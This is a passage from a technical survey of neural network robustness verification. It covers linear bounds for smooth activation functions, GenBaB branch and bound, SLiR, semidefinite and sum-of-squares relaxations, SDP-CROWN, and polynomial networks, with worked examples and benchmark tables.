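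The sigmoid's smaller M does not by itself reduce the chord errors. Because tanh(t) = 2·sigmoid(2t) − 1, every tanh network is equivalent to a sigmoid network in which each neuron's input range is twice as wide and its output is doubled. These two changes offset the smaller M, so the chord errors are the same.

### Chords and tangents

For positive t, tanh is concave, so any chord lies below the curve and gives a lower bound, while any tangent lies above it and gives an upper bound. For negative t, tanh is convex, so the tangent gives the lower bound and the chord gives the upper bound.

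If the range includes both signs, a tangent may cut through the curve. To find an upper line, start at the left end of the graph and tilt a line until it just touches the concave part, at a point d where

tanh(d) − tanh(l) = tanh′(d)·(d − l).

For l = −2, d is about 0.77. The tangent at any point between d and u is also a valid upper line. A tangent slightly to the left of d is not valid, because it passes below the curve at l. If u is smaller than d, as in the range from −2 to 0.5, the chord is the upper line. The lower line is the mirror image. The equation for d has no simple solution, so verifiers approximate d with a binary search. An estimate slightly to the right of the true d still gives a valid line.

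*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* introduced CROWN, which handled tanh, sigmoid and arctan and could also use quadratic functions as bounds. Later versions tune the point where the tangent line touches the curve, much as α-CROWN tunes the slopes for ReLU. Semidefinite methods describe tanh with quadratic constraints instead.

GELU is harder to bound. It falls to about −0.17 near t = −0.75 before it rises, so even an interval bound has to check more than the two ends of the range. It is also concave below −√2, convex from −√2 to √2, and concave again above √2 (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026, *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*). SiLU has the same shape, but its curvature changes sign near −2.4 and 2.4. For both functions, the right combination of chord and tangent depends on which of the three zones the range overlaps.

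*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reduces bounding GELU to a few cases. If the input range lies on one side of 0, it contains at most one inflection point, so the method for S-shaped curves works. If the range includes both signs, the upper line is the chord, and the lower line is a tangent whose point of contact can vary between two limits. Kern, Manino and colleagues distinguished more cases and got much tighter initial lines, but the difference was minimal after gradient tuning.

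### The two-neuron network again

With tanh as φ, the two-neuron network computes tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2). Its true maximum is 2·tanh(1), about 1.523, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the interval bound is 2·tanh(2), about 1.928. The line through the left end that touches the curve near 0.77 is roughly 0.582·t + 0.199. Adding the lines for the two neurons cancels x2 again:

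f ≤ 1.163·x1 + 0.398 ≤ 1.561.

This is within 0.04 of the true maximum without any splitting. For ReLU the same method gave 3 when the truth was 2.

Tuning the tangent point removes the remaining error, which no choice of slopes could do for ReLU. The tangent at t = 1 is a valid upper line because 1 is to the right of 0.77. At the true maximum, both neurons have input 1, where this tangent touches the curve, so the bound is exactly 2·tanh(1).

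It is tempting to credit smoothness, but GELU is smooth too and does almost as badly as ReLU:

| φ | True maximum | Interval bound | Linear bound, no splitting or tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| GELU | 1.954 | 3.909 | 2.909 |
| tanh | 1.523 | 1.928 | 1.561 |

How tight the upper bound can be at t = 1 depends on which way the curve bends. Tanh is concave for positive inputs, so an upper line can touch it there. For GELU on this range, as for ReLU, the chord is the tightest upper line, so tuning can't close the large gap between the line and the graph at t = 1.

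### GenBaB: branch and bound for curves

Shi and colleagues built GenBaB to extend branch and bound beyond ReLU, and it is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB treats the network as a graph of operations and needs a linear lower and upper bound for each, including operations with two inputs. For a product xy with x ≥ a and y ≥ c, for example, (x − a)(y − c) can't be negative, and expanding it gives

xy ≥ cx + ay − ac.

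The upper limits of x and y give a second lower bound in the same way. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid lower bound, so GenBaB tunes the weight with gradients. Upper bounds work similarly. This lets GenBaB handle activation functions as well as the products and divisions in vision transformers.

A ReLU neuron has one sensible place to split, at 0. For a curve, the verifier has to choose a point p between l and u. GenBaB picks the p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two halves. For example, tanh is almost flat on the right of the range from 0 to 4. With a chord as the lower line and the tangent at the midpoint as the upper line, the area between them is 1.86 before splitting. A split in the middle, at 2, reduces the total area to 0.59, and a split near 1.3 reduces it to 0.34.

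Solving this minimization at every split would be slow, so GenBaB computes the answers in advance. For functions of one input, it stores the best p for each pair of l and u from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.01. This took between 49 and 112 seconds per network for the four activation functions in the experiments. During verification, it uses the p stored for the nearest pair. A slightly wrong p can't make a proof unsound, since every split still covers the whole range.

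Before any splitting, GenBaB saves linear bounds on every neuron in terms of the network's inputs, and it uses these to choose which neuron to split. To score a candidate, it replaces the lines bounding that neuron's activation function with the tighter ones from the split, then uses the saved bounds to express the result directly in terms of the inputs. BaBSR, an older heuristic for ReLU, gives less precise estimates because it stops the calculation early and discards the remaining linear terms.

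The main experiments used CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples, with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per problem. For each network, Shi and colleagues kept 100 images, after removing those that plain CROWN could verify and those for which an attack succeeded. The table shows how many of the 100 were verified for networks with four layers of 100 neurons. "Basic branching" means a generalized BaBSR that always splits intervals at the midpoint.

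| Activation | No branching | Basic branching | With GenBaB's choice of neuron | With its branching points too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

The rows can't be used to tell which activation is easiest to verify, because the filtering left a different set of images for each network. Choosing the right neuron accounts for most of the gain on sigmoid, tanh and sine. The precomputed points help GELU most. PRIMA, an earlier verifier that relaxes several neurons together, proved none of the sigmoid and tanh problems and doesn't support sine or GELU.

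The gains are smaller on larger networks. With 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB proved 24 problems for sigmoid (16 without branching), 22 for sine (4 without) and 39 for GELU (27 without). Basic branching also proved 39 on the GELU network, so the new heuristics did not raise the count there. On a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons, branching raised the count only from 6 to 10. It helped much more on a GELU network with convolutions and skip connections, raising the count from 24 to 74 at ε = 2/255.

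Shi and colleagues also tested older MNIST networks on the first 100 test images, without filtering. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB verified 71 images, compared with 65 for the verifier VeriNet and 53 for PRIMA. At most 93 were provable, because an attack succeeded on the rest. On the tanh network of the same size, tested at a smaller radius, GenBaB verified 65 of a possible 94 with or without branching. Shi and colleagues suspect that the initial bounds were too loose for branching to help, because the networks had not been trained for robustness. Marabou's published results include 96 proofs on a nine-layer sigmoid network, but attacks succeeded on all but 92 images, so at least four of those proofs must be wrong.

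A benchmark from power-grid planning is closer to a real application. A network proposes how much each power plant should generate, and the verifier checks the plan against physical constraints that contain sines, squares and products. An attack found a counterexample to one of the 23 properties. GenBaB proved the other 22, while the verifier without branching proved 16.

### A valid line for every slope

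Someone has to work out the lines for each new activation function by hand, and this is slow and easy to get wrong. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, avoid most of this work with a method called SLiR. It picks the slope m first and then computes how far up the line has to move:

b(m) = the maximum of φ(t) − m·t for t between l and u.

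For any slope m, let b(m) be the maximum of φ(t) − m·t over the neuron's input interval. The line m·t + b(m) is then never below φ on that interval. Using the minimum instead gives a line that is never above φ. The verifier can therefore tune m without rechecking soundness at each step.

For tanh, the maximum lies either at an end of the range or where the slope of tanh equals m, which means tanh(t) = ±√(1 − m). With m = 0.5 on the range from −2 to 2, the points to check are −2, −0.88, 0.88 and 2. Of these, t = 0.88 gives the largest value of tanh(t) − 0.5·t, which is 0.266. The upper line is therefore 0.5·t + 0.266, and the limit for the two-neuron network is 1.533. A slope of 0 gives the interval bound of 1.928, and a slope of about 0.42 gives the exact maximum.

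For GELU and SiLU, no formula gives the points where the slope equals m, so SLiR encloses the function between two piecewise linear ones before tuning begins. It joins points on the graph with straight segments, then shifts each segment until it provably lies above or below the curve. To find how far to shift them, SLiR needs only a limit L on how steep the function can be. For any two sample points on the graph, a line of slope −L from the left point and a line of slope L from the right point meet in a V that the function can't drop below. SLiR samples the function again at the bottom of the lowest V and repeats until the estimate is close enough. It can then compute b(m) by checking only the ends of the segments.

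SLiR needs 154 lines of code for a set of functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN. Kern, Antal and colleagues compared the two methods without branch and bound. On MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, SLiR proved 33 properties for sigmoid and 21 for tanh, while α-CROWN proved 33 and 20 in about two-thirds of the time SLiR took. On a convolutional MNIST network with ε = 8/255, SLiR proved 75 properties for GELU and 76 for SiLU, while α-CROWN proved 70 and 47.

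SOL, a 2023 method that computes one pair of lines per neuron without tuning them, had already reached 73 and 76 on the last two networks. So good initial lines account for nearly all of SLiR's result on GELU and SiLU. Tuning mattered more for a less common function, 1 − e^(−e^t), where SLiR proved 32 and SOL proved 24.

### The same architecture with different activations

None of these results compares activation functions fairly, because the networks, images or radii differ. A fair test would train the same architecture with each function and run one verifier on all of them. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes a benchmark meant to compare ReLU with sigmoid, but the ReLU network had eight hidden layers and a perturbation radius of 0.015, while the sigmoid network had six hidden layers and a radius of 0.012.

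*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) compares ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks that each have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The networks represent barrier functions. A barrier function assigns a number to every state of a controlled system, and its sign marks a region that the controller can keep the system inside. Verifying the ReLU networks took 15 seconds for one small system and 274 seconds for another. For the sigmoid and tanh networks, the SMT solvers dReal and Z3 hadn't finished after three hours. In a third case, a spacecraft rendezvous, the ReLU network passed verification within four hours and the tanh network turned out to be unsafe.

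The 2023 comparison used the same architecture throughout, but it verified the ReLU networks with a new method designed for them and the others with general-purpose solvers. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) used tanh throughout because it gave the largest safe regions. On identically trained networks, linear bounds were far faster than SMT solvers and scaled to much larger networks. Much of the gap in 2023 was therefore probably due to the tools.

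Sigmoid and tanh are easier to compare because the same verifiers handle both. On MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, *PROVEN* (2018) reports certified radii of 0.022 for tanh and 0.028 for sigmoid with two layers, and 0.007 for tanh and 0.018 for sigmoid with four. Each function is a rescaled version of the other, so the difference must come from the trained weights.

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 networks. These include twelve tanh networks and twelve sigmoid networks, paired so that each pair has the same layers and training method. On MNIST, with ε = 0.012 and 600 problems per function, VeriNet solved 556 for tanh and 581 for sigmoid, while α,β-CROWN solved 319 and 306. Changing the verifier therefore changed the count by more than 200. Changing the function changed it by at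 most 25, with VeriNet solving more sigmoid problems and α,β-CROWN more tanh problems. On CIFAR-10, VeriNet solved no problems for either function, and α,β-CROWN solved 497 for tanh and 538 for sigmoid, mostly by finding counterexamples. The collection also includes matching ReLU networks, but König reports their results only pooled with those of other architectures.

The tests of SLiR provide the cleanest comparison of six smooth functions, because they used the same verifier, the same 100 images and one architecture per dataset. The table shows how many properties SLiR proved, out of those that an attack could not refute.

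| Activation | MNIST, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LiSHT, t·tanh(t) | 86 of 95 | 0 of 56 |
| SiLU | 76 of 86 | 23 of 61 |
| GELU | 75 of 92 | 21 of 60 |
| Mish, t·tanh(ln(1 + e^t)) | 66 of 92 | 20 of 60 |
| LogLog, 1 − e^(−e^t) | 32 of 85 | 28 of 39 |
| AtanSq, arctan(t)² − t | 25 of 88 | 16 of 59 |

The choice of function makes a large difference on both datasets, but the ranking changes between them. LiSHT goes from first to last, and LogLog from second-worst to best. GELU and SiLU, the two functions most common in large models, stay close together on both. The six functions don't include ReLU, and there is only one network per function and dataset, so chance differences in training may explain part of the spread.

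## Semidefinite relaxations: nonlinearities as quadratic constraints

CROWN bounds each neuron separately, so without splitting it can't prove a limit below 3 for the two-neuron ReLU network, whose true maximum is 2. Semidefinite relaxations can do better because they also reason about products of variables. They start from the fact that z equals ReLU(t) exactly when

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ t,  z(z − t) = 0.

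The equation forces z to be 0 or t, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. Input limits can also be written as quadratic constraints, since x lies between −1 and 1 exactly when x² ≤ 1. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) introduced this approach to verification, and *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) writes out the full robustness problem this way. At this stage the description is exact, so the problem is as hard as before.

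### From products to a matrix

List the variables of the two-neuron network as v = (1, x1, x2, z1, z2) and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, whose 25 entries are the products of every pair. Write P[z1x2] for the entry that holds z1·x2. All the conditions are linear in these entries. For the first neuron, z1(z1 − x1 − x2) = 0 becomes

P[z1z1] − P[z1x1] − P[z1x2] = 0.

A matrix of the form vvᵀ has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. The relaxation drops this condition, the only nonconvex one left, and requires only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Equivalently, if we square any weighted sum of the variables, such as x1 − z1/2 − z2/2, and replace each product with the matching entry of P, the result must not be negative. Optimizing a linear function over such matrices is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem for which standard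 solvers exist.

The squares can mix any of the neurons, so they preserve relations that separate triangles lose. On the box, the SDP proves a limit of 1 + √2, or about 2.414. The remaining error comes from the missing rank condition, which would force P[x2x2] to equal x2². The matrix that reaches 2.414 has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, but its P[x2x2] is 1 instead of 0.

If the input set is the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1 (an ℓ2 ball) instead of the box, the true maximum is still 2, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The disc constrains the two inputs jointly, so when x1 is 1, P[x2x2] has to be 0. This rules out the impossible matrix, and the SDP's bound is exactly 2. CROWN's bound is 2.414, because each neuron's input can reach √2 somewhere on the disc and CROWN allows both to do so at once.

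| Input set | True maximum | Interval bound | CROWN | SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.414 |
| Disc | 2 | 2.828 | 2.414 | 2 |

The gap widens with dimension because the smallest box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners at distance √n·ρ from the center. For a CIFAR-10 image, this distance is about 55ρ.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares linear programs with an SDP on an MNIST network with 200 ReLU neurons and an ℓ2 radius of 1. Linear programs with a triangle for each neuron verified 9% of 200 test images. An SDP with the same bounds on the hidden neurons verified 53%, and attacks failed on 54%. A 2026 paper from the same group lists the same network and radius, but attacks in that paper failed on only 50.5%. If both tests used the same images, at least five of the SDP's 106 proofs must be wrong. Even without those five, the SDP verified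 more than five times as many images as the linear programs.

### Proofs by sums of squares

Every SDP has a dual problem, which searches for multipliers that prove a limit. For the disc, write t1 and t2 for the two neurons' inputs, s for z1 + z2 and d for z1 − z2. The multipliers then give this identity:

2 − z1 − z2 = (1 − x1² − x2²) + (x1 − s/2)² + (x2 − d/2)² + (1 − s/2)² + d²/4 − z1(z1 − t1) − z2(z2 − t2).

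The first term can't be negative on the disc, the squares are never negative, and the last two terms are 0, so z1 + z2 is at most 2. Anyone can check this by multiplying out.

This is a sum-of-squares proof. It shows that a polynomial is never negative on a set by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares, plus the set's inequalities times nonnegative multipliers, plus its equations times any multipliers. The multipliers can be polynomials. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) explain in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* that allowing higher degrees brings the provable bound ever closer to the true maximum, provided that the set is bounded and meets a technical condition. However, the number of unknown coefficients grows rapidly with the degree.

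Multiplying known inequalities together strengthens the SDP with less computation. On the box, z1 − t1 and 1 + x2 are both nonnegative, so their product is too. Requiring this product and its mirror image, (z2 − t2)(1 − x2), to be nonnegative is enough to lower the proven bound from 2.414 to 2.25.

### When the relaxation is exact

Chiu and colleagues prove that the relaxation is exact for a single ReLU layer whose inputs t fill a ball centered at zero. This result covers the two-neuron network on the disc. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) proves exactness for one-layer problems in which the network has a single neuron, the input set is an ellipsoid, or the input set is a box and each neuron receives a different input. Each case requires further conditions.

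Their 2026 paper allows some sharing of inputs when the input set is a box. Each unstable neuron may share inputs with at most one other, and the shared inputs must affect both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to a scale factor. Under these and some further conditions, degree-four sum-of-squares proofs are exact. The two-neuron network doesn't qualify, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are not multiples of each other.

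Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) found a formulation that is exact for ReLU networks of any depth. They split each neuron's input into a positive and a negative part, so that every variable is nonnegative, and require P = BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries. But even testing whether such a B exists for a given matrix is NP-hard. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, study the simplest tractable version, which only requires P to be positive semidefinite with no negative entries. On tiny, untrained random networks with two inputs, this relaxation matched the exact MILP answer in all but two cases. It remains open whether it stays this tight on trained networks.

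### The cost of a full matrix

With n variables, P has about n²/2 distinct entries. The largest network that Chiu and colleagues tested has 65,546 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, so P would have more than two billion distinct entries. The usual solvers are interior-point methods, and the computation in each of their steps grows roughly as n³, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies it by about eight. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an interior-point solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each.

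Much of the work since 2018 has tried to make these relaxations less computationally demanding. DeepSDP, which Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas introduced in 2019, works with the dual problem. It describes the input set, the activation functions and the output condition with one matrix each and searches for multipliers that make the sum of the three semidefinite. DeepSDP can handle activation functions other than ReLU, but its matrices still cover the whole network.

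Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) used first-order methods, which take many gradient steps that each require little computation, and which need less memory than interior-point methods. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) replaced the large matrix with a smaller one for each pair of neighboring layers and required the matrices to agree where they overlap. For ten layers of equal width, this reduces the computation per step by a factor of about 14.

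Other researchers write P as YYᵀ, where Y has only a few columns. In Zhang and colleagues' version Y has two, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to n. The new problem isn't convex, so a solver can stop at a local optimum that is not a valid bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for a separate certificate that the solution is globally optimal, but the search still requires solving an SDP as large as the original.

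Verifying an image normally requires a separate SDP for every wrong class. Boyer and colleagues combine these into one by adding a 0-or-1 variable for each wrong class, so that the optimization selects the class with the smallest margin. They also remove stable neurons from the matrix. Despite such improvements, Chiu and colleagues consider SDP solvers impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons.

Even on small networks, the tighter bounds take far longer to compute. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) computed output ranges for the ACAS Xu networks using an SDP with extra constraints between neurons. The ranges were about a quarter as wide as α-CROWN's, but each bound took 258 seconds on average, not counting the time to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. α-CROWN needed 3.1 seconds for a whole network.

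### Deep networks and vanishing interiors

Interior-point methods need the permitted set to have an interior, which for an SDP means that at least one permitted matrix has only positive eigenvalues. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025), Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues found that this interior disappears as ReLU networks get deeper.

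They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on MNIST images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels and calculated how large the smallest eigenvalue of P could be. The average was about 2×10⁻⁵ for two layers, 4×10⁻⁹ for eight, and effectively zero from ten layers on. Although the solver used 512-bit numbers, which are far more precise than usual, it finished only 18% of the problems with ten layers and none with sixteen, compared with 98% at each depth up to eight.

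One cause is a neuron that never becomes active. Its output z is always 0, and if the verifier's upper bound on z is also 0, the constraints force P[zz] to be 0. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has a zero eigenvalue, so a single such neuron removes the interior. Verifiers delete the inactive neurons they can identify, but finding all of them is about as hard as the original problem. Neurons with very small weights have a similar effect because they keep a diagonal entry close to zero.

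Ueda and colleagues tried five remedies on full-size MNIST images, and two helped. One allows a small error in the equation z(z − t) = 0, and the other removes the upper and lower bounds on hidden neurons. Both enlarge the permitted set, so proofs stay sound. With ten layers, the solver converged on every problem under either remedy, compared with 14% for the original SDP and 2% for the layer-by-layer version. With sixteen layers, it converged on 66% of problems when the bounds were removed and 24% when the small error was allowed. Convergence does not imply that the solver proved the property.

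Removing the bounds on hidden neurons barely loosened the results, so Ueda and colleagues conclude that those bounds do more harm than good. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead calls tight bounds on hidden neurons critical for SDPs on deep networks. The disagreement may come from the test cases, because Ueda's group could measure the loss of tightness only on problems that every method solved, and nearly all of these involved networks with at most eight narrow layers.

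### SDP-CROWN

Chiu and colleagues avoid the full matrix by using the SDP only to improve one number per layer in CROWN's backward pass. At a layer with inputs t, this pass needs a lower bound on c·ReLU(t), where c is a vector of coefficients. CROWN uses a linear bound, g·t + h, that holds for every t in a box. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes g and computes a new constant h so that the bound holds on a ball.

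A layer's weight matrix can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of its spectral norm, and ReLU never increases distances. Multiplying the input radius by these norms therefore gives a radius ρ for which the ball around some center t̂ contains every possible t.

To find h, SDP-CROWN needs a lower bound on c·ReLU(t) − g·t over the ball. It splits each t_i into a positive part u_i and a negative part v_i, with u_i·v_i = 0, and relaxes the problem as before. The ball links the neurons only through a single sum of squares, so a 3 × 3 matrix for each neuron is enough. The dual then has an explicit formula:

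h = −½ [λ(ρ² − |t̂|²) + |φ|²/λ],  φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λt̂_i, g_i + λt̂_i, 0).

|·| is the Euclidean norm, and the layer adds only one parameter, λ. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune λ together with the slopes. The backward pass then continues as usual.

For the two-neuron network on the disc, an upper limit on z1 + z2 is a lower limit on −z1 − z2, so c = (−1, −1). CROWN's slopes are g = (−½, −½), the center is 0 and ρ = √2. The formula gives h = −λ − 1/(4λ), which is largest at λ = ½, where it equals −1. Therefore

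z1 + z2 ≤ (t1 + t2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2,

which is the exact limit. CROWN uses the same slopes, but its constant is √2 instead of 1. For n neurons and a ball centered at zero, the improvement in this constant can be as large as a factor of √n.

Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on 200 images each, after retraining the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a small change in the input can change the output. On the largest, a CIFAR-10 network with 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255 and took 73 seconds per image. At most 72.5% of the images were provable. α-CROWN verified 2.5%, and β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which also branch, verified 5% to 6% with a limit of 300 seconds.

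The retraining also favored the simple method of multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which verified 47.5% of the images on that network almost instantly. On a large MNIST network, this method verified 77%, close to SDP-CROWN's 79.5%. On the MNIST network with 200 ReLU neurons, SDP-CROWN verified only 32.5%, fewer than the three branching tools (36% to 41%) and far fewer than the full SDP.

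### Keeping the shape of the ball

A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. For example, if the two neurons received x1 + x2 and x1 + 0.9·x2, the disc would become a thin ellipse along the diagonal, and the round ball that SDP-CROWN puts around it would have about 38 times its area. Training for small Lipschitz constants limits this excess, but ordinary networks are not trained this way.

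The 2026 method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the condition that t is the image of a ball under the weight matrix. Using this condition exactly would again require a large semidefinite constraint, so the method replaces that constraint with a stricter one that is easier to check. The replacement works because no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix exceeds the largest sum of absolute values in a row. In a convolutional layer, most of the matrix entries are zero, so a graphics processor can compute these sums quickly. The method also tunes the slopes g freely instead of taking them from CROWN.

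The table shows verified accuracy in percent for seven of the 14 networks that Chiu and colleagues tested. Of these, only the first two were trained to have small Lipschitz constants. The second column is the share of images on which attacks failed.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Highest possible | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 50.5 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 |
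| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| MNIST CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 98 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 98.5 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 75.5 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 |

On the five ordinary networks, multiplying Lipschitz constants verified nothing, and the original SDP-CROWN lost most of its advantage over branching tools. The new method improved on the best earlier result by 17 to 57.5 percentage points without branching, and took 4 to 25 seconds per image. It applied the new condition only to the first layer of these networks. All these results are for ℓ2 balls, whereas most VNN-COMP benchmarks use boxes.

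### Smooth functions

No set of quadratic conditions describes tanh exactly, but some conditions hold everywhere on its graph. Since tanh(t) always lies between 0 and t, it satisfies the sector constraint z(t − z) ≥ 0. Its slope is never negative and never exceeds 1, which gives a slope constraint linking any two neurons:

(z1 − z2)((t1 − t2) − (z1 − z2)) ≥ 0.

DeepSDP can use such constraints in place of the ReLU equations, but they are loose. For the two-neuron tanh network on the box, the sector constraint and z² ≤ 1 allow both neurons to output 1 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The resulting upper bound is 2, while the true maximum is 1.523 and even interval arithmetic gives a tighter bound of 1.928.

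Khalife and colleagues fit tighter quadratic constraints to tanh for inputs between −20 and 20. They sample points on and off the graph and solve a small optimization problem to find a quadratic q(t, z) that is positive at the points on the graph and negative at those off it. Each candidate then needs a sum-of-squares proof that it is nonnegative on the whole graph. Because tanh isn't a polynomial, they divide the input range into ten pieces, enclose tanh on each in a narrow band around a polynomial of degree at most seven, and prove that q is nonnegative throughout every band. Eight constraints found this way, together with z² ≤ 1, replace the generic pair.

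The experiments covered 27 sizes of tanh network, with 100 random networks of each. The generic constraints gave output ranges 39% to 95% wider than the new ones did. With 16 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's ranges were 8% narrower on average than those from the new constraints, but with 64 they were wider at every depth tested, by up to 27%. On the largest networks, which had six layers of 64 neurons and 40 inputs, the new constraints took 378 seconds, compared with 18 for the generic ones and 22 for α-CROWN, which ran on a graphics processor.

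## Polynomial networks: exact answers for one layer, rising degree for many

The quadratic equation z = t² describes squaring exactly, whereas quadratic conditions can only approximate tanh. A network that uses squaring as its activation function computes a polynomial, and a verifier can work with that polynomial instead of treating each neuron separately. For one layer of squares, this often gives the exact minimum margin without relaxation. Each further layer doubles the polynomial's degree, so exact answers soon become impractical.

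### One layer of squares is a quadratic form

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of h neurons, and neuron j outputs the square of wj·x + bj. The margin between two classes is then

m(x) = a1(w1·x + b1)² + … + ah(wh·x + bh)² + c,

where aj is the difference between the two classes' output weights for neuron j. Multiplying out gives a quadratic function of the n inputs,

m(x) = xᵀQx + q·x + r, with Q = a1·w1w1ᵀ + … + ah·whwhᵀ.

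Each neuron adds a matrix of rank one, so Q has rank at most h. Conversely, Akbari and Jamshidi (2026) show in *Algebraic Expressivity Certificates for Shallow Polynomial Neural Networks* that h neurons without biases can represent every quadratic form of rank at most h. A bilinear layer also produces a quadratic form, but each of its neurons multiplies two different linear functions and can add two to the rank.

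Many different sets of neurons compute the same quadratic form. The two-neuron network, for example, satisfies

(x1 + x2)² + (x1 − x2)² = (√2·x1)² + (√2·x2)².

With both inputs between −1 and 1, interval bounds give a limit of 8 for the left-hand network and 4 for the right-hand one, although both compute the same function. Rewriting a ReLU network without changing its function can also make a property harder to prove. A verifier that works with Q avoids this problem because Q depends only on the function.

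### A ball is easy, but a box can be hard

Let the input set be a ball of radius ρ around x0, and write y = x − x0. The margin is then m0 + g·y + yᵀQy, where m0 is the margin at x0 and g is its gradient there. Minimizing this function over the ball is the trust-region problem. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) notes that semidefinite programming finds the global optimum and that several special-purpose algorithms use the problem's structure to solve it efficiently.

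The method needs only one multiplier, λ ≥ 0. Inside the ball, λ(|y|² − ρ²) is never positive, so adding it can only lower the margin:

m ≥ m0 + g·y + yᵀQy + λ(|y|² − ρ²).

The matrix of the right-hand side is Q + λI, whose eigenvalues are those of Q raised by λ. Once they are all positive, the right-hand side is bowl-shaped and has a single lowest point. Let μ1, …, μn be the eigenvalues of Q, and let gi be the component of g along the i-th eigenvector. The lowest value is then

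m0 − λρ² − ¼[g1²/(μ1 + λ) + … + gn²/(μn + λ)].

Every such λ gives a valid lower bound on the margin. The S-lemma, a classical theorem about pairs of quadratic functions, guarantees that the largest of these bounds equals the true minimum. Semidefinite relaxations are usually inexact because they drop the rank condition, but they are exact when there is only one quadratic constraint. The verifier computes the eigenvalues once and then searches for the best λ, which takes polynomial time.

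A box has a separate constraint for every input, so the S-lemma no longer applies. If Q has no negative eigenvalues, the margin is convex and standard methods still find its minimum quickly. In general, though, the output weights aj have both signs, and the problem is NP-hard.

Max-cut, a well-known NP-hard problem, shows why. The task is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each node a variable xi between −1 and 1, and minimize the sum of xi·xj over all edges. This sum is linear in each variable separately, so it has a minimum at a corner of the box, where every variable is −1 or 1. An edge then contributes −1 if its ends are in different groups and 1 if they are in the same group, so the minimum gives the largest cut. A layer of squares can compute the sum with two neurons per edge, because

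4·xi·xj = (xi + xj)² − (xi − xj)².

### The two-neuron network with squares

With φ(t) = t², the two-neuron network computes

f = (x1 + x2)² + (x1 − x2)² = 2·x1² + 2·x2².

On the box, the true maximum is 4, at every corner, but the interval bound is 8.

Bounding each neuron with straight lines is no better. An upper line for t² on this range must be at least 4 at both ends, so it is also at least 4 in the middle. At x1 = x2 = 0 both neurons have input 0, so the two upper lines add up to at least 8 however they are tuned. A verifier that treats each neuron separately therefore does worse with squares than with ReLU, GELU or tanh.

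The quadratic form gives the exact maximum immediately. Here Q is twice the identity matrix, so its only eigenvalue is 2 and f is at most 2(x1² + x2²). The maximum is therefore 4 on the box and 2 on the disc of radius 1.

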